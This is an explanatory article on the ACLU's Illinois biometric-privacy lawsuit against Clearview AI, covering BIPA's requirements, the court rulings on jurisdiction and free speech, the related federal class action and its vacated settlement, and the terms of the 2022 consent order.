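# ACLU v. Clearview AI: the Illinois biometric privacy lawsuit and its 2022 settlement

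## What was Clearview accused of, and what does Illinois law require?

On 28 May 2020, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, and five other groups sued Clearview AI, a New York facial-recognition start-up, in an Illinois state court. They accused it of making faceprints of Illinois residents from online photographs without their consent. A faceprint is a set of numbers, computed from a photograph of a face, that lets software recognise the same face in other photographs. The two sides settled, and according to the ACLU's page about the case, the court signed a consent order on 11 May 2022, which records the parties' agreement without deciding who was right. The order permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. For five years, it also bars sales to the Illinois police and nearly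 everyone else in the state.

### How a Clearview search worked

Clearview ran a search engine for faces. Kashmir Hill, the *New York Times* reporter who exposed the company in January 2020, later said on the radio programme Fresh Air that a user uploads a person's photograph and gets back the places on the internet where that person appears.

Clearview first had to fill its database, a stage engineers call enrolment. *Clearview Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2020), filed in court in May 2020, describes software that searches the open web for image files and downloads them along with the addresses of their web pages. According to the ACLU's *Complaint* (2020), a face recognition system then finds the faces in an image and measures their features, often at about 80 points, to capture such things as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the cheekbones. It reduces the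 measurements to a numerical value and stores the result so that similar-looking faces lie close together. Clearview called a faceprint a "facial vector", and Hoan Ton-That, its co-founder and chief executive, described the company's system as a neural network that sorts photographs with similar vectors into "neighborhoods".

To identify someone, a customer uploaded a new photograph. The same algorithm computed a faceprint from it, compared it with the stored ones and returned the matching images, each with a link to its source. The software could do this without storing anyone's name. According to a law firm's memo for Clearview, which the plaintiffs quoted, the linked pages frequently contain further information about the person, and a staff directory or an alumni magazine will usually give the name.

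The security writer Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition*, reproduced the *Times*'s report that Clearview claimed to have copied more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other sites. The plaintiffs restated this as more than three billion *faceprints*, though images and faceprints are not quite the same. In the *Defendant's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss*, which it later filed with the Illinois court, Clearview wrote that it scanned facial vectors on "certain of the photographs", and it accepted the plaintiffs' figure only for the purposes of that motion.

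A reporter who used California's privacy law to obtain Clearview's file on her got links to images posted as far back as 2004, some of them on pages that no longer worked. According to the ACLU, Clearview also kept a faceprint after the photograph's owner had deleted the photograph or made it private.

### What the Illinois statute requires

The plaintiffs sued under the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA. The law grew out of the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that had supplied Illinois shops with scanners that let customers pay by fingerprint. In the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008) for 30 May, Representative Kathy Ryg, who presented the bill, said that the company had stopped its services that March and that thousands of customers of Jewel-Osco, Shell and other chains were left wondering what would happen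 to their biometric and financial data. A bankruptcy court in California had just approved the sale of the database. The House passed the bill by 113 votes to none.

The legislature reasoned in the Act's opening findings that a person can change a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint or a face, so someone whose biometric data has leaked "has no recourse".

BIPA protects "biometric identifiers", which it limits to a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". The definition excludes photographs. Much of the later argument was about whether the Act covers data derived from a photograph. The plaintiffs argued that although the Act doesn't cover photographs, it does cover a faceprint computed from one, because the faceprint is a scan of face geometry. Clearview replied that the exclusion extends to whatever a company derives from a photograph,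 and that every item on the list refers to a scan of somebody physically present.

The central duty is in section 15(b). Before a private entity collects or otherwise obtains a person's biometric identifier, it must do three things:

1. tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier;
2. tell the person in writing the specific purpose, and for how long it will collect, store and use the identifier;
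3. receive a written release, which the Act defines as informed written consent.

The section covers "a person's or a customer's" identifier, so on its face a company owes these duties to strangers as well as to its customers. This made the Act a serious threat to Clearview. A shop with a fingerprint scanner can hand each customer a form, but a company that copies billions of pictures from the web has no dealings with the people in them and often cannot identify them until after it has computed their faceprints.

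Section 15(a) also requires a company that holds biometric identifiers to publish a written policy with a schedule for destroying them when the original purpose for collecting them is satisfied or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Other parts of section 15 forbid companies from selling or otherwise profiting from biometric identifiers and restrict their disclosure.

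BIPA also lets private people enforce it, which is a large part of why companies fear it. Under section 20, any "person aggrieved" may sue and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are greater. They may also recover legal costs and obtain an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). A million negligent violations would therefore cost a billion dollars. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method, but that limit did not exist when the ACLU sued.

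Section 25 contains the Act's exemptions. One covers financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, a law on financial privacy. Section 25(e), which matters far more here, exempts contractors, subcontractors and agents of a "State agency or local unit of government" when they are "working for" that body. It does not mention federal agencies.

Legislators chose this government-contractor exemption late in the process. An earlier Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* would have covered public agencies as well as companies, with wide exceptions for law enforcement, and would have required an agency's subcontractors to comply to the same extent as the agency. The House dropped public agencies from the bill, and Ryg told members that a study committee would look at government use of biometrics instead. As a result,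 the law covers a supermarket's fingerprint scanner but not a police department's face searches. For years, it was open to dispute how far the exemption protected a company with both public and private customers. In April 2026, an Illinois appellate panel held that the exemption covers only violations within the scope of a vendor's government-contracted work (Wood, 2026, *Illinois Panel Limits BIPA Exemption For Gov't Contractors*).

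### Who sued, and why

All six plaintiffs were organisations, suing on behalf of the people they represent or serve. The ACLU and its Illinois affiliate had more than 35,000 dues-paying members in the state, and the affiliate had campaigned for BIPA's passage. The Illinois State Public Interest Research Group, a consumer advocacy body, also sued for its members. The complaint named a few of the people the plaintiffs sued for, including the crime novelist Sara Paretsky, whose picture appears online whenever she tours with a book.

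The other three plaintiffs worked with people for whom an unwanted identification could be dangerous. The Chicago Alliance Against Sexual Exploitation gives legal help to survivors of sexual violence. The Sex Workers Outreach Project Chicago supports current and former sex workers and allows photographs at its meetings only if everyone in the picture agrees. Mujeres Latinas en Acción serves Latina women and their families, many of them undocumented immigrants or survivors of domestic violence. In the ACLU of Illinois announcement of the suit, Mallory Littlejohn of the Alliance said that survivors hiding from a stalker can change their names and addresses but not their faces.

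The groups sued in their clients' place because of the same danger. A survivor who sued in her own name could reveal her new identity to the man she had fled. A sex worker could expose herself to harassment, and federal authorities might use the case to find and deport an undocumented immigrant. The groups also alleged harm to themselves, because clients who feared being recognized on the way to an office or an outreach van might stop coming.

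### What the plaintiffs alleged

The complaint's single count alleged that Clearview had violated section 15(b) of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act by capturing Illinois residents' faceprints without notice or a written release, and section 15(a) by not publishing a retention schedule. The complaint discussed Clearview's customers at length, but the count did not invoke the Act's separate ban on selling biometric data.

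The allegations about those customers came mostly from the press. In February 2020 BuzzFeed News obtained internal Clearview records from an unnamed source and reported that people at 2,228 law enforcement agencies, companies and other institutions had run nearly 500,000 searches. The plaintiffs repeated both figures. More than 200 of the organisations were companies, including Walmart, Kohl's and Bank of America. Ton-That had said on television the same month that the product was "strictly for law enforcement".

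The court never tested these numbers, but there is a fair amount of evidence for them. Clearview confirmed to Fortune (2020) that hackers had stolen its entire client list. BuzzFeed's reporters authenticated the logs, which covered about 2,900 institutions, and counted only those with at least one account and one search. Clearview's lawyer said the material contained "numerous inaccuracies" but did not list them. When BuzzFeed later put the data to the public bodies named in it, 335 confirmed that their employees had tested or used the software, 210 denied it and 1,161 did not respond, according to a passage that FlowingData (2021) reproduced. The denials are weaker evidence than they seem, because several institutions had denied any use and then found accounts when they asked their staff.

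"Client" may be the wrong word for most of these organisations, which had only free trials, typically of 30 days. Clearview often gave the trials to individual employees without their managers' knowledge. Bank of America insisted that it had never been a client, which could be true even though the logs showed more than 1,900 searches by its staff. The distinction hardly mattered to the plaintiffs. If anything, casual access by unsupervised individuals was more alarming for a person in hiding.

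For Clearview's use in Illinois, the plaintiffs relied on a second report, BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Says It Will No Longer Provide Facial Recognition*, published three weeks before they sued. It reported that more than 105 Illinois entities had used Clearview. By late February 2020, the Macon County Sheriff's Office had run nearly 2,000 searches, the Naperville Police Department nearly 1,700, and the Chicago Cubs baseball team 15. The complaint left out the heaviest Illinois user in the report, the Illinois secretary of state's office, which had run nearly 9,000 searches. It also left out the Chicago Police Department, which had paid $49,875 for two years of access for 30 people. Most of the Illinois entities were local police departments, whose contractors are exempt under section 25(e).

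The plaintiffs sought no damages, only a declaration that Clearview had violated BIPA, an injunction and their legal costs. The injunction would have required Clearview to destroy the faceprints it had collected unlawfully and to obtain written consent before making more. Other people were already suing for money, and Biometric Update's *ACLU takes Clearview AI to Illinois court for alleged biometric privacy violations* reported two earlier BIPA cases against the company. A payment of $1,000 or even $5,000 would also do little for someone who was hiding from a violent former partner and whose face was still in the database.

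### The accounts Clearview cancelled in May 2020

Clearview had already promised to restrict its business by the time the ACLU sued. David Mutnick, an Illinois resident, filed a proposed class action in federal court in January 2020 and later asked for a preliminary injunction. In its reply of 6 May, Clearview told the judge that it was cancelling the accounts of all customers without ties to law enforcement or another government body, and of every entity based in Illinois. It also promised to filter out photographs that it could link to the state. The company argued that this left nothing for an injunction to forbid, and that any further step would "effectively put Clearview out of business".

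The ACLU and its co-plaintiffs thought this inadequate, mainly because Section 15(b) governs the *collection* of faceprints. Closing customers' accounts changes who can search the database but does not address how the faces got into it, and Clearview had not offered to seek anyone's consent. The plaintiffs also objected that the company had given no proof of the cancellations and could reverse them at any time. Clearview had promised to keep the new practices only "until the relevant legal issues are resolved", and a leak had already contradicted Ton-That's assurances about who used the product. Finally, the plaintiffs noted that a promise about every "entity" in Illinois left out accounts held by individuals there.

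That October, Clearview also relied on the cancellations when it asked the Illinois court to dismiss the ACLU's case. Besides raising defences based on free speech and the limits of state law, it argued that section 25(e) exempted all its operations because it now licensed its technology only to governments. The text of the exemption makes this argument weak, because Clearview's government customers included federal agencies, which section 25(e) does not name, and the company had copied and scanned most of its photographs before any particular police department asked it to look for anyone.

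## Did free speech or the limits of state law protect Clearview?

Clearview moved to dismiss the ACLU's case on 7 October 2020. A judge can dismiss a case at this stage if the court has no power over the defendant or if the claim would fail in law even assuming every alleged fact were true. Clearview argued that Illinois courts had no jurisdiction over it and that BIPA did not apply outside Illinois, did not cover faceprints made from photographs, interfered with interstate commerce, and violated the First Amendment. On 27 August 2021, Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson of the Circuit Court of Cook County rejected all five arguments.

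### How far Illinois law could reach

A state court can hear a claim against an out-of-state company only if the company directed its activities at the state and the claim arises from, or relates to, those activities. Clearview was a Delaware corporation that worked from New York and kept no servers in Illinois. It had sold subscriptions to Illinois customers, but it argued that these sales were irrelevant because the lawsuit was about collecting faceprints. Clearview relied on *Gullen v. Facebook*, a 2016 case in which a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim over face scans even though Facebook had a sales office in the state. Facebook ran its software on every photograph users uploaded, so the judge did not think it had targeted Illinois.

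The ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, filed that November, argued that Clearview had put Illinois residents' faceprints into a database and then sold access to that database in Illinois. It also pointed out that a federal judge in Chicago, Sharon Johnson Coleman, had already rejected the same defence in David Mutnick's case. Judge Meyerson agreed with the plaintiffs. According to Law Street Media, she held that Clearview's marketing in Illinois made it reasonable for the company to expect a lawsuit there, and that the plaintiffs were suing over the same activities that linked it to the state, which were collecting, organising and selling biometric information. The question was closer than the result suggests, because the complaint's only count was about collecting faceprints and publishing no retention policy, so the judge had to treat collection and sale as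 parts of one business.

Clearview next argued that BIPA did not apply to its conduct outside Illinois. Illinois courts apply a state law only to conduct in Illinois unless the legislature clearly provided otherwise, and BIPA has no such provision. Under *Avery v. State Farm*, a 2005 decision of the Illinois Supreme Court, the relevant events must have happened "primarily and substantially" in the state. Clearview said it had downloaded, scanned and stored the photographs elsewhere, and that it made no difference where the people in them lived. In earlier BIPA cases against Google and the photo-printing company Shutterfly, the plaintiffs' photographs had been uploaded from Illinois, whereas the ACLU's members had never dealt with Clearview. The plaintiffs answered that Illinois may regulate what companies do with its residents' biometric data.

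Judge Meyerson sided with the plaintiffs. Judge Coleman considered the same argument in a federal case in the Northern District of Illinois, *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2022). Courts consider where the plaintiff lives, where the harm occurs, where the parties send and receive communications, and where the company carries out its policy. The plaintiffs in the Illinois subclass lived in Illinois, and they alleged that Clearview had failed to notify them there and had contracted with hundreds of Illinois entities. Judge Coleman found this enough for the claim to survive, but she thought the question depended heavily on facts and was best decided after the exchange of evidence, so Clearview could have raised it again.

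Clearview also relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over trade among the states. Under this rule, a state may not control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders. New York legislators had recently considered four bills like BIPA and passed none, and Clearview argued that Illinois could not override that choice. Clearview also cited the plaintiffs' allegation that it could not filter out every Illinois resident because many online photographs carry no reliable information about where they come from. It argued that it would therefore have to avoid any photograph that might show someone from Illinois, wherever the photograph had been taken.

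This was a serious problem for a state law applied to the whole web, though the plaintiffs denied that BIPA interfered with other states' rules. Judge Meyerson rejected Clearview's argument, and Judge Coleman later rejected it in the federal litigation. She reasoned that if the violations had plausibly occurred mainly in Illinois, they had not occurred wholly outside it. She also refused to consider Clearview's assertion that Illinois residents made up only a small part of its database, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss cannot rely on facts not alleged in the complaint.

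Clearview's weakest argument was that BIPA's exclusion of photographs also covered faceprints made from them. According to JURIST's *Illinois court denies Clearview AI's motion to dismiss privacy lawsuit* (2021), Judge Meyerson held that it makes no difference whether a company scans a photograph or a live person. Clearview hardly defended its reading at the hearing, choosing to rest on its written briefs. In the federal case, it left the argument out of its reply brief, and Judge Coleman suggested that this was probably because courts had uniformly rejected it. She adopted the reasoning of an earlier decision against Google, in which the judge held that a biometric identifier is the set of measurements used to identify someone, not the medium they come from.

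### Is making a faceprint a form of speech?

The First Amendment argument could have done the most damage to BIPA, because a successful constitutional defence might have protected other companies that analyse public photographs. Clearview began with *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of pharmacy records and wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. Clearview said it did both when it collected publicly visible photographs, analysed them and returned search results. It argued that BIPA restricted this speech based on its content, so the court had to apply strict scrutiny. Under that test, which few laws pass, a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Clearview also argued that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in photographs on public websites.

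Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer supported Clearview in a friend-of-the-court brief they filed with Duke University's First Amendment clinic in December 2020. They too argued that gathering and analysing public photographs is protected speech. This view deserves to be taken seriously, because a reporter who compares thousands of public pictures to identify someone in a crowd is also gathering and analysing information, and it would be worrying if a state could require the consent of everyone involved. The plaintiffs answered the brief separately in the ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Surreply to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* of January 2021.

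The ACLU, which often brings free-speech cases, argued that taking a faceprint is conduct rather than speech. Vera Eidelman, one of its attorneys, compared Clearview to a burglar who steals documents in order to publish them. She argued that the burglar has no constitutional right to break in just because he plans to publish, and Clearview has no right to take faceprints without consent just because it plans to show people search results.

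The comparison to a burglar is imperfect, because a burglar enters a place that is closed to him, while Clearview started with photographs that were open to everyone. The ACLU's best reply is that the faceprint was never public. People who post a holiday photograph show what they look like, but they do not publish the measurements that let software find them among billions of other faces. In its brief, the ACLU likened a faceprint to a fingerprint or a DNA profile. Judge Coleman accepted the distinction between photographs and faceprints for purposes of the federal motion and wrote that Clearview's argument "oversimplifies" the allegations.

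Judge Meyerson took a middle position. She accepted that the First Amendment gave Clearview's activities some protection, but she treated BIPA as neutral about the content of speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a law must serve an important interest and burden speech no more than that interest needs. The version she used comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card in protest, and it has four requirements:

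1. *The government has the power to pass the law.* The ACLU argued that Illinois plainly has the power to regulate the capture of biometric identifiers. In the federal case neither side discussed this requirement.
2. *The law furthers an important government interest.* Judge Meyerson pointed to the privacy and security of Illinois residents and to the difficulty of giving people any meaningful remedy once someone has compromised their biometrics.
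3. *That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.* BIPA leaves Clearview free to collect and republish public photographs and to give an opinion about who is in them. It restricts only the taking of faceprints without notice and consent.
4. *The law restricts speech no more than necessary.* The judge found that the consent rule met this requirement because it "returns control over citizens' biometrics" to the people at risk.

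The quotation comes from an account by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case. Clearview had also complained that the consent rule would hurt its business model. Judge Meyerson answered that this was because Clearview had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints" without checking whether the process was legal in every state. She also rejected the idea that public information is free for any use, as Biometric Update's *US judge rules biometric processing of public data not protected* reported.

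Critics still disagree about which test Judge Meyerson should have used. A commentary on the ruling from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, compares BIPA with the robocall law that the Supreme Court considered in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). The Court found that law content-based because it treated calls differently according to their topic. According to the commentary, BIPA also depends on a topic, since it covers the analysis of human faces but not animal faces. Judge Meyerson had instead emphasised the source of the information. If the critics are right, BIPA would have to survive strict scrutiny. The comparison seems strained, though, because BIPA applies regardless of what a company wants to say about a face. Judge Coleman similarly wrote that the Act neither restricts a particular viewpoint nor targets public discussion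 of an entire topic.

A better objection, under the fourth requirement, is that the consent rule comes close to banning any search engine that covers strangers' faces, because the company cannot ask people for consent before it knows who they are. Judge Meyerson blamed Clearview for going ahead anyway, but a more cautious company would have had the same problem. The rule may still be justified, since a weaker one, such as letting people opt out, would leave most people in the database without their knowledge.

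### The defence that Clearview had saved for later

Judge Meyerson had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so her ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding whether Clearview had violated BIPA. As a trial court decision, it did not bind other courts.

Clearview filed its answer on 24 September 2021, along with a counterclaim (a defendant's own claim against the plaintiffs). It now relied on the government-contractor exemption. Clearview had already claimed that protection in its motion to dismiss, but said in a footnote that it was not seeking dismissal on that ground because the complaint alleged that it had private customers. It planned to raise the exemption at summary judgment, when a judge can consider evidence. The parties settled in May 2022 without a ruling on the exemption.

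### The federal class action

Meanwhile, people who wanted damages were suing Clearview in federal court. In 2021, a judicial panel sent eleven of these cases to Judge Coleman in Chicago for joint pretrial proceedings, under the name *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. The plaintiffs sued on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database, with separate subclasses for Illinois, California, New York and Virginia. Unlike the ACLU, they accused Clearview of unlawfully selling and disclosing biometric data as well as collecting it.

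On 14 February 2022 Judge Coleman refused to dismiss most of the case. She reasoned much as Judge Meyerson had on the First Amendment, finding that Clearview's process combined speech with conduct and that BIPA passed the *O'Brien* test. She also let the plaintiffs pursue Clearview's founders, Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz, personally, because they had allegedly directed the scheme.

Clearview's lack of money was the harder problem. By October 2021 its database held about ten billion images, and even a modest award for each person would have bankrupted the company. The parties began mediation in mid-2022 with Wayne Andersen, a retired federal judge, but the talks failed because the plaintiffs wanted a large payment that Clearview said it could not afford. When the talks resumed in February 2023, both sides accepted that any deal would have to give the class a share in the company's value.

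Judge Coleman of the Northern District of Illinois approved the resulting settlement in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* on 20 March 2025. The class would receive the value of a 23% stake in Clearview if the company went public, merged or sold itself. The parties estimated that Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. A court-appointed settlement master could also sell the class's rights, or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the final approval, if he did so by 30 September 2027. The lawyers would receive 39.1% of any money recovered.

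The settlement administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. At the estimated valuation, payments would have averaged roughly $250 to $485 per claim after lawyers' fees but before other costs. Illinois claimants would have received ten shares each, claimants from California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one.

The settlement did not require Clearview to change its practices. Sixteen class members objected, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia filed a brief against the deal. One objector wrote that she wanted Clearview to stop and did not care whether it went bankrupt. Class members had sued over an invasion of their privacy, and their compensation would now grow if the company responsible did well, so it is easy to see why people disliked the arrangement.

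### Why the appeals court rejected the settlement

Two of the objectors, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed with the help of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. On 13 July 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated the approval. Hamilton (2026) wrote the opinion, *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, for a three-judge panel.

The court based its decision on how the plaintiffs' side had divided the money. Because the stake was fixed at 23%, a larger share for Illinois residents meant a smaller share for everyone else. Yet every class representative who approved the deal was from one of the four favoured states, and no lawyer represented only the people who would receive a single share. A representative from Illinois had no reason to seek a better ratio for someone in Ohio. Judge Hamilton accepted that BIPA claims were stronger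 than the nationwide claims, but he reasoned that the court could not tell whether a ratio of ten to five to one was fair, because nobody had bargained for the people receiving one share.

None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four new ones. Judge Hamilton also agreed with the objectors that this was a potential "red flag" and told the district court to examine the reasons for the change if the parties reached another deal.

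The objectors' other arguments failed. Judge Hamilton held that a settlement paid in company value of uncertain worth can be fair, because the alternative was a serious risk of bankruptcy that might have left the class with nothing. He also thought the class could fairly settle without an injunction, partly because the ACLU's settlement had already restricted Clearview's private business, which weakened the class's best claims for further restrictions. The nationwide claims were even weaker. They rested mainly on unjust enrichment, the principle that a company should give up money it gained unfairly, and the objectors could not name a biometric privacy class action in which a court had granted an injunction on that basis.

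The case has gone back to the district court, and the class has no approved settlement. The parties can negotiate again, this time with separate representatives and lawyers for the nationwide class, or continue the litigation. Judge Hamilton said a new settlement need not resemble the old one. If they settle on similar terms, the district court will have to examine Clearview's finances itself and estimate what the revenue option is worth.

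### No appeals court has decided the free-speech question

The Seventh Circuit did not discuss the First Amendment, and no other American appeals court has decided whether the amendment protects Clearview from BIPA. The closest decision is *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, issued in California in May 2025. Clearview had tried to end that privacy suit under the state's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants get weak lawsuits over their speech on public issues thrown out early. Clearview argued that supplying information to the police was protected because doing so helped the government deliberate.

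The California Court of Appeal disagreed. According to Bloomberg Law, the judges held that creating a face database and selling it to law enforcement was not speech protected by the anti-SLAPP law, because Clearview's interest was commercial and it was not trying to contribute to public debate. The ruling suggests that an appeals court might be sceptical of Clearview's constitutional defence too. But the judges were interpreting a state procedural law in an unpublished opinion, and they did not decide whether a state may require consent before a company makes a faceprint.

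## What does the settlement forbid, and what does it allow?

The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* with Clearview, dated 4 May 2022, contains all the settlement's terms. The parties filed it on 9 May with a draft order, and on 11 May Judge Meyerson signed the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc*. The order sets out only the restrictions on who may access the database. The terms on deleting faceprints, opting out and filtering photographs appear only in the agreement, though the court kept the power to enforce both documents.

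Much of the settlement resembles what Clearview had promised in May 2020. The plaintiffs had objected that the company could reverse those promises whenever it liked. The settlement largely resolved that objection, but it did much less about how Clearview adds faces to its database.

### The permanent ban on private customers

The order permanently bars Clearview from giving any private company or individual in the United States paid or free access to its database. It also bars access for government employees who are not acting in their official capacity. Although the plaintiffs sued under an Illinois statute, the ban applies nationwide.

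The ban has two exceptions. Clearview may give a private customer access if this is consistent with the exemptions in section 25 of BIPA, or if it complies with section 15, which contains the consent rules. The second exception is of little use to Clearview, which has no practical way to get written releases from the people in its database. Even if they consented, section 15 would not let Clearview profit from their faceprints.

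The first exception matters more, mainly because of banks. FindLaw's *Illinois Statutes Chapter 740. Civil Liabilities § 14/25. Construction* reproduces section 25(c), under which BIPA does not apply "in any manner to a financial institution" covered by the federal financial privacy law. It is less clear that Clearview may therefore sell to a bank, because the exemption covers the bank, and Clearview, which collected the faceprints, is not one.

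Still, both sides seem to have thought such sales possible. The ACLU's *Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* referred to BIPA's "exceptions allowing sales to certain types of businesses". The agreement also bars sales to private entities in Illinois for five years even where section 25 would permit them, which implies that section 25 permits some.

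### The five-year ban in Illinois

Until 11 May 2027, Clearview may not provide its service to any state, county or local agency in Illinois, including the police, or to contractors working for those agencies in the state. The ban covers the agencies' individual employees, even when they are on official business. It also covers every private entity located in Illinois, including those that BIPA would exempt.

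The settlement temporarily bars Clearview from selling to Illinois police, a restriction the plaintiffs might not have won at trial. BIPA's government-contractor exemption covers companies working for the Illinois police, so a judge might have found that Clearview violated the Act and still left it free to serve them. Floyd Abrams, one of Clearview's lawyers, stressed after the settlement that the company could lawfully have sold to Illinois police and had agreed not to for a while.

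In return, the settlement does not restrict Clearview's sales to federal agencies, "even those in Illinois", to agencies of other states, or to the contractors of both. This is more permissive than BIPA, whose exemption does not mention federal agencies. The plaintiffs agreed not to challenge those sales, but they could not waive anyone else's right to sue.

### Seven possible customers

The table applies the clauses to some typical cases. "Yes" means only that the settlement does not prevent access, since other laws might.

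| Who wants access? | In December 2026 | After 11 May 2027 | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop in Ohio | No | No | It is a private entity and no BIPA exemption fits it. |
| A bank in New York | Probably (uncertain) | Probably (uncertain) | BIPA exempts banks, but perhaps not a company that supplies them. |
| The same bank in Illinois | No | Probably (uncertain) | The five-year ban covers even exempt private entities. Afterwards the New York answer applies. |
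| Chicago police | No | Yes | The permanent ban does not cover government agencies. |
| An immigration office in Chicago | Yes | Yes | Federal agencies are outside both bans. |
| Indiana police | Yes | Yes | Agencies of other states are outside both bans. |
| A police officer searching for private reasons | No | No | The permanent ban covers employees acting outside their official capacity. |

The answer for the Illinois bank assumes that the bank is "located in Illinois", a phrase the agreement does not define. A New York bank with a Chicago branch could buy access at its head office and let its Chicago staff run searches. That would defeat the purpose of the ban, but a court would have to decide whether the arrangement broke the terms.

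The rules for police officers outside Illinois are also less clear than the table suggests. Clearview used to offer free trials to individual officers without their departments' knowledge. The ACLU listed an end to this practice among the settlement's terms, but no clause mentions an employer's approval. An officer who uses a secret trial account to investigate a real robbery is arguably acting in an official capacity. The ACLU's best answer is that the officer must also be acting "on behalf of" the agency, which is hard to do if the agency doesn't know about the account.

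### Deleting faceprints and making them again

Clearview agreed to delete every faceprint that was in its database before it stopped serving private customers, but the same paragraph of the settlement lets it make the faceprints again while it operates under a BIPA exemption or complies with the consent rules. The plaintiffs acknowledged that Clearview "will re-create or already has recreated" them. Clearview did not have to delete the photographs, so it could use them to make new faceprints of the same people.

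The clause makes some sense under Clearview's reading of the government-contractor exemption. On that reading, the old faceprints were a problem because Clearview had made them while it also had private customers, and new ones would be lawful because it now worked only for governments. The plaintiffs did not agree with this reading, and the agreement records only that Clearview "represents" that it operates under an exemption.

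There is good reason to doubt that representation. The exemption covers a contractor working for a "State agency or local unit of government", and in an Illinois statute "State" may well mean Illinois alone. If so, the settlement stopped Clearview from having any qualifying customer until May 2027. If agencies in states such as Indiana or Ohio also count, Clearview has a stronger case, but under the April 2026 appellate ruling on the exemption it would still have to show that scanning billions of faces in advance was part of its work for those agencies. The plaintiffs agreed that re-creating the faceprints in this way does not breach the settlement, so someone else would probably have to challenge the representation.

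Clearview could not delete the old faceprints immediately because it had to preserve evidence for other lawsuits. It had 14 days from the order to stop using them for anything except those lawsuits, and it must delete them within 14 days after it no longer has to preserve them. The federal class action is still going on, so the faceprints probably still exist.

In May 2022, the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data and stop obtaining more, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO imposes £7.5m monetary penalty on facial recognition database company*. Clearview was still fighting that decision in October 2026. It argued that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

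### The opt-out and the photograph filter

Illinois residents can use an online form to ask Clearview to keep them out of its search results, including those that police see. They submit a photograph of themselves, and Clearview makes a faceprint from it, uses the faceprint to block matching results and tries to avoid collecting more pictures of the person. Clearview may not use the photograph for anything else, except to meet its duties to hand over evidence in lawsuits. Unlike the ban on Illinois customers, the opt-out has no expiry date, though a change in the law could modify it.

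The opt-out reverses BIPA's approach by putting the burden on the individual, who has to find out about Clearview and then send it a picture. That is a lot to ask of a domestic violence survivor who is trying to hide her current appearance from strangers. Clearview also promises to honor opt-outs only "to the best of Clearview's ability", and it does not have to delete the faceprints of people who opt out.

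Clearview paid $50,000 for internet advertisements about the opt-out, less than half a cent for each of Illinois's about 12.8 million residents.

For people who do nothing, the only protection in the database itself is a filter, which Clearview must maintain until 11 May 2027. It removes photographs from search results if their data shows that someone took them in Illinois or uploaded them there. Clearview had announced measures like this before the lawsuit, and the ACLU had explained in its complaint why they would miss most Illinois faces:

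- Most social media sites strip location data from photographs before publishing them. Many people also turn off location tagging on their phones, and many digital cameras cannot record a location at all.
- Few public photographs carry the internet address from which someone uploaded them. Even when they do, the databases that match such addresses to places are unreliable and often cannot narrow one down beyond a region of several states.
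- Clearview had also promised to avoid web pages with "Chicago" and "Illinois" in their addresses or titles, but the vast majority of pages do not contain these words.

The settlement specifies only the checks on location data. It doesn't address the first two criticisms, and the specified checks don't include the third measure.

The filter also depends on where a photograph comes from, so it doesn't protect a Chicago resident photographed on holiday in Florida but might protect a Florida tourist photographed in Chicago. Clearview can keep the photographs it filters out. It promised not to use them for five years, except for litigation, so they could return to the search results after that.

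### Who can enforce the settlement?

Only Clearview and the six organisations can enforce the settlement. An Illinois resident whose opt-out request Clearview ignores cannot sue under the agreement, though she could ask one of the organisations to do so. Clearview gave up the right to argue that the organisations lack standing, meaning a sufficient legal interest to bring a case. The agreement also binds Clearview's successors, so it would still apply if someone took over the company.

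Detecting violations is a bigger difficulty, because Clearview does not have to submit to audits or report who its customers are. The public learned about its private customers in 2020 because of a leak, and the plaintiffs might need another leak to learn of a violation.

For their part, the organisations dropped their existing claims and promised not to bring future ones over the business practices described in the complaint or in Clearview's counterclaim. This covenant not to sue extends to other laws as well as BIPA, and lasts only while Clearview complies with the settlement. The organisations can ask the court to modify it if two conditions are met:

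1. the five-year Illinois ban has expired; and
2. a material change in the law would prohibit or limit Clearview's sales to Illinois state and local agencies.

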